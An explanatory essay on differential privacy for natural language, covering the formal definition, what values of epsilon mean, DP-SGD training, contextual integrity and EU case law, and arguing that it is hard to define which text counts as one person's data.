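# Differential Privacy for Natural Language: What Counts as One Person's Data?

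## What does differential privacy promise?

A randomised computation satisfies differential privacy (DP) if the probabilities of its possible results change only slightly when one protected unit of the input changes, for instance when one patient's record is removed from a medical database. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006 with statistical databases in mind, and large companies and government agencies now use it when they publish figures drawn from sensitive data. Researchers also use it to train language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing. It is much harder to tell which words in a collection of emails are one person's data than which row of a medical table belongs to which patient, and the usefulness of a guarantee for text depends on which words are counted as one person's.

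### Why exact answers leak

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes how an outsider can learn about one patient from a hospital database that answers only questions about large groups. An outsider who knows that Mr X is in the database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two counts shows whether Mr X has the trait. Publishing the records without names is no safer. Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in an "anonymised" dataset by matching it with public voter lists.

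The subtraction trick works on text too. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP* (natural language processing), imagines a curator, the trusted party who holds the data, with one document for each person. The curator publishes the documents' average length. Anyone with a leaked copy of all the documents but one can then work out the length of the missing document.

Randomness weakens such attacks, as an old survey technique shows. An interviewer asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. The respondent flips a coin in private and, on tails, tells the truth. On heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. A "yes" is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, but it doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is yes. The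 interviewer can still estimate the share *p* of people whose true answer is yes, because the expected share of "yes" replies is 1/4 + *p*/2.

### The definition

DP turns that factor of three into an adjustable limit. A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the whole process that produces what the curator releases, such as adding noise to a single count or training a language model. Neighbouring datasets differ in exactly one privacy unit (also called a record), the portion of data that the guarantee protects. S can be any collection of results, such as "all counts above 500" or "all models that complete a sentence about Mr X with the correct diagnosis". The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M, since the data stay fixed.

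The number ε (epsilon) sets the factor, e^ε, by which a probability may change, where e ≈ 2.718. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output could not depend on the data at all, so it would be perfectly private but useless. Larger values allow more dependence and give weaker protection. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so a probability can neither rise nor fall by more than the permitted amount. The coin survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

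The number δ (delta) is a small additive allowance. Without it, as Dwork (2011) observes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, a result that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on every neighbour and so, one step at a time, on every dataset. Many practical methods, including the usual way of training neural networks with DP, need a δ above zero, but it has to be tiny. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, consider a mechanism that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one person's data shifts its output probabilities by only 1/*n*, so it satisfies the definition with δ = 1/*n*, even at ε = 0. Practitioners therefore set δ below 1/*n*. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, mention 1/*n*^1.1, which is about one in four million for a million units. They consider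 ε below ten reasonable and ε below one strong.

The definition of differential privacy can treat two datasets as differing in one unit if one dataset has an extra unit, or if one unit has been replaced with another. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is about twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement convention. Comparing two published values of ε therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

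### What a value of ε means

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, translate ε into a limit on suspicion. Their adversary already holds every record in the dataset except the target's, and knows the target's attributes as well. The only thing left to find out is whether the target is in the dataset. If the adversary starts with probability *p* that the answer is yes, then after seeing the output, with δ = 0, that probability is at most

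*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·e^−ε).

The reason is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs. The adversary's new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the output's probability with the target in the data to its probability without. DP caps that ratio at e^ε. If the adversary starts with a 10% suspicion, the odds are 1 to 9, and at ε = 1 they can grow to at most 2.72 to 9, which is about 23%. The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the new odds.

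How far a 10% suspicion can move when δ = 0:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds (e^ε) | Lowest the suspicion can fall | Highest it can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.9% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.0005% | 99.96% |

A starting suspicion of 10% does not allow the largest increase. The formulas of Kazan and colleagues imply that at ε = 1 the largest possible jump is about 24 percentage points, from 38% to 62%, while at ε = 10 a suspicion of under 1% can rise to more than 99%. These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker who knows less than this imaginary one will usually stay well below them. Still, at ε = 10 the mathematical guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. People who accept such values are relying on plausible attacks being weaker than the worst case, and they have to estimate how much weaker by attacking their own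 systems.

A positive δ slightly complicates this reading. Kazan and colleagues consider employees who answer yes or no to whether their manager supports them adequately. The manager sees only noisy totals, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. If the manager initially gave even odds that a particular employee said no, there is at least a 99% probability that the manager's estimate will be between 48% and 52% after seeing the totals. Kazan and colleagues also correct the common misreading that this δ means the δ = 0 guarantee fails once in ten million times. Other authors drop the all-knowing adversary and assume instead that people's records are independent. What DP means when they are not is disputed.

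### Several units at once

A guarantee for one unit automatically yields a weaker one for several, known as group privacy. Take two datasets that differ in *k* units and line up the intermediate datasets between them, so that each differs from the next in a single unit. Apply the inequality at the first step, substitute the second step into the result, and continue. Each step contributes another factor of e^ε and another, enlarged, δ. After *k* steps an (ε, δ) guarantee for one unit has become a guarantee of

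(*k*ε, *k*·e^((*k*−1)ε)·δ)

for the group. The first term grows in proportion to *k*. The second grows exponentially: with ε = 1 and ten units, δ swells by a factor of about 81,000, so that one in a million becomes 8%.

Ponomareva and colleagues give the mild example of a service that protects each account at ε = 1. A customer with two accounts has an effective ε of 2. In the table's terms, a 10% suspicion about that customer could rise to at most 45%, rather than 23%, so the guarantee is weaker but still meaningful. With ten accounts, the ceiling would be 99.96%. The guarantee is designed to weaken this way. Dwork and Naor (2010) note in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that the purpose of a statistical release is to disclose facts about large groups, so the protection of a group has to fade as the group grows.

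### How to train a model with DP

Language models need protection because they can memorise training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding particular training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model assigns them very high probability. People can sometimes extract those sequences by prompting the model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that this happens far more often when a passage occurred ten or more times in the training data than when it occurred once.

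The standard remedy is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it its present form. A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. Training adjusts them in many small steps, and at each step the computer works out a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that indicates how to change the parameters so that the network does better on that example. One could train in the ordinary way and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody has a tight bound on how much the finished parameters depend on one example, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues therefore limit the influence of each example at every step:

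1. Sample. Pick each of the N training examples at random with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. Clip. Compute the gradient of each chosen example separately. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
4. Update. Move the parameters a small distance against the noisy average.

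Clipping makes the proof possible. A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, so one unusual example could change the model a lot. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise proportional to C masks a change of that size. Sampling also helps, because most examples are left out of most steps.

Privacy losses accumulate over the training steps. The simplest way to bound the total is to add up the values of ε and δ, but over thousands of steps the sum is too large to be useful. Much of the contribution of Abadi and colleagues was a better way to track the total. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 and their method gave ε ≈ 1.26. Leaving δ aside, that lowers the maximum to which a 10% suspicion can rise from 99.9% to 28%, with no change to the training. The guarantee holds even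 against someone who has the model's parameters and controls all the other training data. It also covers anything done with the model later, including the text it generates, because no computation on a DP output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

All of this depends on the proof, because nobody can tell whether an output is differentially private by looking at it. Habernal examined ADePT, a published system from Amazon Alexa for rewriting people's utterances with DP. It encodes each utterance as a list of numbers, clips the list and adds noise. Its designers used one measure of length for clipping and another for choosing the noise. The true influence of an utterance was therefore √*n* times their figure, where *n* is the length of the list, or roughly 6 to 32 times for typical systems. This meant that ADePT was not differentially private. In a simulation with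 lists of only 32 numbers, almost no utterance had the promised protection.

### What DP never promised

People in a dataset can still be harmed even when the privacy proof is correct. In Dwork's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary rise. They rise whether or not she took part, because the insurer knows that she smokes and the finding applies to smokers generally. DP limits only the harm that comes from taking part. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe the promise as follows: whatever an adversary already knows, the adversary draws nearly the same conclusions whether or not my data are in the database. If DP instead promised the same conclusions as if nobody's data had been used, no study could teach anybody anything.

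Dwork and Roth hold that the study did not violate Mary's privacy, because it affects a smoker in the same way whether or not she takes part. This is a reasonable convention, but someone could equally say that Mary lost some privacy and that the study was worth it.

Nobody can keep the study and rule out every such loss. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can meet this standard. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary learns little from this remark alone, but can combine it with the database to work out her exact height, even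 if Gross is not in the database.

The proof generalises the trick. Readers of a useful release learn something they could not have predicted, and that information can serve as an encryption key. An adversary's background knowledge could therefore include any secret about a person, encrypted with a key derived from the release. The encrypted secret looks like random noise before the release, but the adversary can decode it afterwards. Ordinary encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the reader of published statistics and the adversary may be the same person. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", and the theorem shows that damaging background knowledge always exists, but not that anyone is likely to have it. Its existence is enough to make an absolute promise impossible, so DP instead compares the world with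 a given unit of data to the world without it.

### One row, or one email?

The guarantee depends on what a unit is, but the inequality doesn't specify this. Abadi and colleagues call the notion of adjacent datasets "application-specific", and in their experiments a unit was one image with its label. Dwork models a database as a collection of rows, each with the data of a different individual. This is a natural choice for a medical table with one row per patient, because deleting a row removes that patient from the data. In real deployments, according to Kazan and colleagues, the unit is often one user, but also often one user per day, and sometimes a single action or whether a user made a trip in a given week.

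In a folder of company emails, the unit could be one message, one paragraph of a message, everything one account sent, or everything it sent and received. A curator could train a model at ε = 1 under any of these choices, but the guarantees would differ enormously. If the unit is a message, an employee who wrote 200 of them has, by the group privacy rule, a combined ε of 200, which is too large to give her any meaningful protection. If the unit is everything she sent, those 200 messages have a combined ε of 1, but a colleague's message about her illness belongs to the colleague's unit. Protecting the person herself would require labelling every message with every real person it concerns, and Ponomareva and colleagues say that such labels essentially never exist. The curator still has to choose a unit, because neighbouring datasets, and therefore ε, are undefined without one.

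## Who decides what is private, and how much do people differ?

Whether a fact is private depends on both the context and the person, which makes it harder to choose a privacy unit for a folder of emails. An employee may tell her manager about an illness but keep it from clients, while a colleague with the same illness tells nobody at work. A curator can write a rule that gives different answers in different contexts, but it is much harder to write one that suits people who disagree. It therefore matters how much of the variation comes from contexts and how much from people.

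### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity is the best-known account of how privacy depends on context. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy or a person's control over information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or family life. Many of these norms are unwritten. Colleagues don't ask about each other's salaries, and people get angry when a friend repeats the details of their troubled marriage. A tenant who shows a landlord their finances gives up no privacy, because tenants normally share this information with landlords.

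A complete norm specifies five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but information may also pass in confidence, for money, or under a warrant. The required consent may come from someone other than the subject. Nissenbaum cites an American health privacy rule that lets a provider show psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the psychiatrist approves.

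*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) gives an example of a complete norm: a patient's medical record may go from her primary care physician to a specialist when she requests a referral. Changing any one of the five parameters can change whether sharing the information is acceptable. Nissenbaum names prospective employers and the press among those with whom doctors should not share patients' information. The other judgments below follow ordinary expectations.

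| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Specialist | Patient | Diagnosis | She asked for a referral | Appropriate |
| Doctor | Specialist | Patient | Diagnosis | The specialist pays for it | Breach |
| Doctor | Employer | Patient | Diagnosis | The employer asked | Breach |
| Doctor | Employer | Patient | Dates she can't work | She asked for a sick note | Appropriate |
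| Doctor | Newspaper | Patient | Diagnosis | A reporter asked | Breach |
| Patient | Newspaper | Patient | Diagnosis | She agreed to an interview | Appropriate |
| Doctor | Specialist | Patient's brother | Diagnosis | She mentioned it at her appointment | Unclear |

The sentence "she has epilepsy" could appear word for word in five of these seven flows, so nobody could tell a breach from a proper referral from the sentence alone. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) base their argument about text in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* partly on this dependence on context.

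Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are right but accepts that they can be wrong. To judge a norm, or a new practice that breaks it, she weighs the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values such as autonomy, and then the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of healthcare because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers them and others. The same reasoning may justify a doctor reporting a contagious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes. Nissenbaum expects critics to object that norms often become established because they suit the powerful, and she hopes that her method will expose such cases.

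*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes in a footnote that norms do not govern every possible information flow, so whether a particular flow is appropriate may be indeterminate. A company's use of ten-year-old emails to train a model may well be such a case.

### Co-owners of a secret

Contextual integrity concerns norms that belong to a whole context. The communication scholar Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management, published as a book in 2002, concerns the rules that individuals set for themselves and for the people they confide in. According to *Conceptualization and Operationalization* (Petronio and Child, 2020), people believe that they own their private information and have a right to control it, and they draw a boundary around it. When they tell somebody, they extend the boundary, and the listener becomes a co-owner. The owner expects the listener to follow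 rules about who else may know, how much the listener may pass on, and how far the listener may decide these things alone. Someone who says "Don't tell anybody, but" sets strict rules, while someone who says "tell whoever you trust" leaves nearly everything to the listener. The Center for Communication Privacy Management adds that the listener becomes responsible for controlling the information.

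Studies disagree about whether people follow the owner's rules for private information shared with them. Petronio calls the disruption that occurs when they don't "privacy turbulence". Trouble can also arise without anyone breaking a promise, because two co-owners may want different things. Petronio and Child describe research on young women insured through their parents. The women preferred to control their health information even when they understood that their parents, as policyholders, had a right to co-own it. They feared that their parents would find out about stigmatised treatment, so they delayed care, paid for services that the insurance covered, and used deception.

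Suppose the patient with epilepsy tells her sister about the diagnosis. The two of them may never have spelled out what the sister may do with the information. If the sister emails an aunt about it, the email probably won't include what the sisters agreed, so a later reader cannot tell whether she had permission. The theory does not settle who is right when the sisters disagree, because "ownership" here describes what people believe about their information.

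### What surveys find

Research on particular families can show that people's rules differ, but not how widely. To measure that, researchers often use vignettes, short invented scenarios whose details they vary at random. Each respondent rates many vignettes, which lets researchers separate the effect of a detail, such as who receives the information, from how strict the respondent is in general.

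Some of this evidence points to broad agreement. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, gave 569 respondents vignettes that varied who received information and how they used it. Both factors strongly affected whether sharing "sensitive" information met respondents' expectations. Martin and Nissenbaum also sorted respondents into Alan Westin's older categories of privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned, but the categories proved relatively unimportant. Even the unconcerned judged that the vignettes, on average, did not meet their expectations, and Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that respondents had a "common vision" of what a violation is. In a location-data study described by the Mendoza School of Business, Kirsten Martin varied who collected the data, from family members to employers to the FBI, and found that respondents did not care which technology gathered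 it.

These results show agreement on average, but individuals may still disagree a good deal. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) notes that vignette researchers pool responses, and that their rating scales can be too coarse for fine distinctions.

The recipient does not affect people's judgements in every study. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each, in which someone received their chatbot conversations. The recipients included a hospital, an insurance company and a government agency, and the purposes ranged from assessing mental health to personalising advertisements. Neither the recipient, the purpose nor the topic of the conversations had a detectable effect on how appropriate the sharing seemed. Consent, anonymisation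 and the removal of identifying details had small effects. On a 100-point scale, sharing the conversations without telling the user scored about four points lower than sharing them with prior consent, and leaving in identifying details lowered the score by about two. Even with a hospital as recipient and all of these protections in place, the estimated score was only about 41.

Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of such conversations, whoever receives them. The respondents may instead have had no norm to apply, because hospitals do not normally collect people's chats with a computer program. Either way, people who agree about familiar flows of medical or financial information may not have a settled view of new ones.

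For text itself there is a direct measure of agreement. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included emails from the energy company Enron, medical questions, confessions on Reddit and business reviews. Each participant rated 20 of them, and each text had about 55 raters. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

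α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement among the raters and D_e is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The participants reached 0.39, which means that they disagreed 61% as much as they would have by chance. The average over pairs of raters was higher, at 0.54. Agreement was 0.49 among North Americans and 0.31 among Africans, and it was lowest, at 0.22, among the 51 participants with doctorates. The commercial language models that Meisenbacher and colleagues tested on the same scale reached 0.84 among themselves, so a vague scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the human figure.

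People's average rating is much easier to predict than any one person's. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) compares automatic ratings with these human ratings and reports alphas between 0.56 and 0.74 against the average for each text. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that the models in their study matched individual participants much less well. A curator could therefore estimate how sensitive a text seems to people in general and still misjudge how sensitive it seems to its writer.

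### Different contexts and different people

The figure of 0.39 probably overstates how much people's norms differ, because the raters judged each text on its content alone. One text is a post by a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feels that she is a burden to her husband. Two raters with the same norms could score it differently if one imagined it on an anonymous support forum and the other imagined it in her employer's inbox. Nissenbaum reports that descriptions which omit some of the five parameters are ambiguous, and that people may interpret them differently. A cleaner test would specify all five and measure the remaining disagreement.

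People can disagree about privacy even when they judge specific flows of information. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that older adults in a study of voice assistants agreed unanimously about some flows and split over others. They differed, for instance, over whether others should see the questions they had asked the device. One participant objected that a doctor doesn't have to know everything about a patient. Another at first thought that a company called Matchbox.io should not learn when she did her exercises, but she changed her mind when a card prompted her to consider that the information might help the company create more exercises.

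A rule can accommodate her change of mind because it maps the five parameters to a verdict, so a new condition can produce a new verdict. But it cannot satisfy two people who want different verdicts for the same five parameters. Consent gets around this in simple cases. If a doctor may share a diagnosis when the patient agrees, one patient can say yes and another no. This works when there is one subject and someone can ask her. The woman's post also describes her husband, who sits with his head down and says nothing. If he wanted it kept private and she did not, someone would have to decide whose preference to follow.

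*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, argues that crowdsourced preferences are not privacy norms, since a norm may serve the greater good while conflicting with the interests of a few. On this view, a minority's objections in a survey do not show that a norm is mistaken. That is a fair point about ethics, but it does little to reassure someone who wants her own secrets protected.

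DP was not designed to track either sort of variation. The standard definition gives every unit the same ε and does not specify who receives the information or under what conditions, although Benthall and Cummings, among others, have proposed ways to connect it with contextual norms.

### One text, several people's data

European data protection law is more definite about whose data a text is, and it allows one text to be several people's data. The leading case is *Nowak*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2017. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked the professional body that set it for his script. The body refused, saying the script did not contain personal data. The Court held that his written answers were his personal data. So were the examiner's comments, because they assessed his performance and could have consequences for him. The comments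 were also the examiner's personal data, since the same information can relate to more than one person.

The Court considered opinions again in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Spanish bank Banco Popular Español had collapsed, and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). The Board replaced the names on their comments with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the Board had failed in its duty to inform the people concerned. A lower court annulled that decision, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment.

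The Court reasoned that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it (Jones Day, *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision*, 2025). It also held that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient. The same comments could therefore be personal data for the Board but not for a recipient with no means of identifying who wrote them. Chiara calls this a relative approach (*Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, 2025). In law, as in contextual integrity, the status of a text can depend on who holds it.

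Suppose a colleague writes in an email that an employee's illness has made her unreliable. The remark is the colleague's data under *EDPS v SRB*, because it is his opinion, and also the employee's under *Nowak*, because it is about her. Courts can accept this overlap because they decide one request at a time and never have to divide the sentence between the two people, but a curator has to define privacy units for the whole collection at once.

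## Why is it hard to say which text is one person's data?

A curator who divides a collection of emails into privacy units has to decide where one person's data end. Brown and colleagues argue that free text has no good boundaries of this kind, because people write about each other, repeat what they hear, and can put the same fact in many different ways. They conclude that neither training with DP nor using software to delete private details before training is enough to make a language model "privacy-preserving". The conclusion about DP is more surprising, because DP comes with a proof.

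### The argument in steps

Reduced to numbered steps, their case is this:

1. A language model preserves privacy only if it reveals each secret to the right people in the right contexts. A secret is any piece of private information, however people word it and wherever it appears.
2. A DP guarantee applies at full strength to a secret only if a single privacy unit contains all the text that gives the secret away.
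3. Nobody can reliably mark out all the text that gives a secret away, because people paraphrase it, hint at it and change how they talk about it.
4. Nobody can reliably say whose text it is either. Anyone in the in-group, the people who legitimately know the secret, may write about it, and the in-group changes over time.
5. When a secret spans several units, the guarantee weakens with each extra unit, yet a secret does not become less sensitive because more people know it.
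6. Therefore training with DP, whatever the unit, cannot guarantee that a language model preserves privacy.

Step 1 applies contextual integrity to a model, which is a demanding standard. A friend who remembers a secret but keeps quiet meets it. Brown and colleagues point out that people protect each other's privacy this way, by judging what to say and to whom rather than by forgetting. DP instead limits how much a model learns from any one unit, regardless of who later queries the model. Someone who thinks a model need not behave like a discreet friend can therefore reject the conclusion without disputing any claim about text.

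They write that a unified definition of where secrets begin and end is "very hard if not impossible to achieve for language data". They support this with examples but offer no theorem like the one Dwork and Naor proved against Dalenius's goal.

They also concede that DP's formal guarantee holds however the records in a dataset relate to each other. If a company trains a model at ε = 1 per user, the guarantee holds even if every user wrote about the same secret. The dispute is over how much it protects the people concerned. They say DP protects a person's privacy as much as withholding one user's data would. That is substantial protection in a medical study where each patient contributes one diagnosis, or for a search history that nobody else has seen. They also accept that a model trained with DP is better for users than the same model trained without it, and that models usually leak less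 than the mathematical limit allows.

### Alice's divorce

They use their main example to test what withholding data achieves. Suppose a company wants to train a language model on everyone's messages. Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce, and Bob asks her about the custody of her children. In a separate conversation, Bob tells Charlie about the divorce.

At the first stage, the company has all the messages, including the one in which Alice herself states the secret. Deleting that message would change little, because Bob's messages would remain.

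At the second stage the company deletes everything Alice wrote. This corresponds to user-level DP, in which the unit is all the data attributed to one user. Bob's question about custody remains, because Bob wrote it. It doesn't contain the word "divorce", but a reader can guess that from the mention of custody.

At the third stage, the company deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, including his replies. But Bob also told Charlie about the divorce in a conversation Alice took no part in, and that message remains.

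The example also applies to DP training, which doesn't delete anything but has a guarantee that compares the real data with data in which one unit is different. Suppose each user has a guarantee of ε = 1, and neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one user's messages. Alice's guarantee then compares a model trained on her messages with one trained on other messages in their place. Both training sets include what Bob told Charlie. The model can learn about the divorce from Bob's messages about equally well in both cases, so Alice's guarantee holds even if the model reveals her secret.

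Bob's guarantee does limit the influence of his messages. But removing every trace of the divorce from the data means replacing both Alice's and Bob's messages, which gives a combined ε of 2, as for the customer with two accounts. If three more friends spread the news, the combined ε is 5, and a 10% suspicion that Alice is getting a divorce could rise as high as 94%.

### Four ways in which secrets vary

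A secret may have a fixed format, like a card number, or exist only in prose. It may have one owner or many. The in-group may be small or large, and its members may or may not be free to pass the secret on. Brown and colleagues illustrate these differences with a range of cases, including these:

| Secret | Form | Owners | In-group | What members may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal search history | Free text | 1 | 1 | Nobody else knows it |
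| Developer's contact details on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Fixed format | 1 | Unlimited | Use them to contact the developer |
| Company credit card | Fixed format | Over 100 | Over 100 | Share it inside the company |
| Bob's texts about a mental health crisis | Free text | 1 | 3 | The counsellor may pass them on only if someone is in danger |
| Social security number of an Enron employee's wife | A number inside an email | 1 | 3 | Set up her insurance |
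| Alice's divorce | Free text | 1 or 2 | More than 1 | Bob and Charlie discuss it |
| The Panama Papers before publication | Free text | Over 100 | Over 100 | Discuss them with the other journalists |

Personal data in a fixed format is easier to find because software can search for that format. Brown and colleagues accept that even a small privacy unit may protect a password or social security number that falls entirely inside it. A harder case is a real Enron email they found, in which an employee sent a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife so that the colleague could arrange insurance. The wife did not work at Enron, so under user-level DP she has no unit of her own. Her number is in her spouse's unit, and that unit's guarantee covers it at full strength only if nobody else writes it. If the colleague's reply quotes the original email, the number is in two people's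 units.

Such copying makes the Enron emails hard to divide by user. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) notes that an email has one sender but may have several recipients, and that it may quote text somebody else wrote. The study tracked 13 secrets in the emails, each 10 to 40 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even after duplicate samples were removed, each secret appeared in more than one training sample, from 0.07% of samples for the rarest to 3% for the most common. Thirteen secrets are too few to show how often secrets repeat in general, but they do show that if the unit were one sample, removing a unit would leave copies of a secret in other samples.

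The crisis texts show that much can depend on the rules within an in-group. Bob's counsellor may alert emergency services if Bob is a danger to himself or others, but must otherwise tell nobody. In the first version of the paper, from February 2022, Brown and colleagues have Bob text only the hotline, so the in-group has two people. In the published version he also texts his friend Alice, and the counsellor's professional rules do not apply to her. The same words from Bob could reach a training set by two routes with different rules. One real hotline, the prominent American service Crisis Text Line, admitted that it had shared data to help a for-profit company train models for customer service.

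### Where a secret's text ends

Even when information has a fixed format, people can easily write it another way. They spell out the digits of a number or write an email address as "first initial last name at gmail dot com". Prose gives them far more freedom. Bob could have asked Charlie, "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?", and a search for Alice's name would have missed it. Somebody also has to decide which facts belong to the secret. If the divorce is private, the custody battle probably is too, but it is less clear whether a message a year later that calls Alice single is private.

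Sensitive information may also emerge only when someone combines innocuous facts, as Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) observe in *PIMENTO*. For example, one email might mention that a colleague is away every third Tuesday, and another that she has bought a wig. Neither reveals an illness, but together they suggest one, so protecting each email separately does not protect the combination.

Replacing the revealing words doesn't always help either. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about a medication. A DP method that randomly alters the prompt may replace the medication's name with that of a similar drug. An eavesdropper cannot be confident which drug the user asked about, but can still learn a lot about the user's likely condition.

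The boundaries of private information also change over time. Some members of the LGBTQ community began to reclaim the word "queer" in the 1990s, so a list of sensitive words from before then would misclassify later texts. People also invent new words for forbidden topics to avoid censorship. Some secrets last longer than others. Much of what journalists wrote about the Panama Papers, a leak of legal and financial documents about shell companies, was confidential only until publication, but the names of their sources have to stay secret more or less forever. A curator who fixes the units of privacy before training cannot know which parts will still be sensitive in ten years.

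Some of this difficulty came from the limits of software in 2022. Brown and colleagues had in mind programs that tag sensitive words, and they doubted that language models could follow allusions. Models have since become much better at interpreting text. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent et al., 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios in which one person's data also concerned others, such as group chats and shared calendars. Six of the eight scored over 90% when asked whether the data had several owners, although the right answer was always yes. Seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people concerned, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate, where the right answer was always no. All eight belonged to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are old, so current models may well do better.

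Even a careful reader cannot learn facts that the text leaves out. Bob's message to Charlie could be identical whether or not Alice had already told Charlie the same thing herself.

### Whose text it is

DP for text often assumes that people can protect their secrets by withholding their own data. For example, *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2024) notes that researchers who train translation systems with one sentence as the unit of privacy assume that each sentence belongs to a single person and that any two sentences are independent.

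Alice and the Enron wife are small exceptions to this, and Brown and colleagues describe larger ones. In online whisper networks, people warn each other about someone outside the network. The information they share about that person may come from hundreds of people's conversations, and the person may have written none of it. Facebook built "shadow profiles" of people without accounts, using information those people had not volunteered. It is typically impossible to match each piece of information in web text to a definite owner.

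The in-group is no easier to identify. Friends fall out, employees leave and patients change doctors, so a list of who legitimately knows a secret goes out of date. The list also doesn't match the people who have written about the secret. Charlie may know about the divorce and never mention it in writing, while someone who overheard Bob may write about it to a dozen others.

### Why no number of knowers makes a secret harmless

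Brown and colleagues argue that a curator who cannot list the in-group cannot rely on its size instead, because there is no number *k* at which a secret shared with *k* people becomes harmless. One person confides in a few friends in a group chat, and another tells the same thing to a large support forum. Companies share confidential information with thousands of employees, and more than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers in secret for over a year. But group privacy in effect treats information known to enough people as no longer sensitive, because its protection weakens as the number of units grows.

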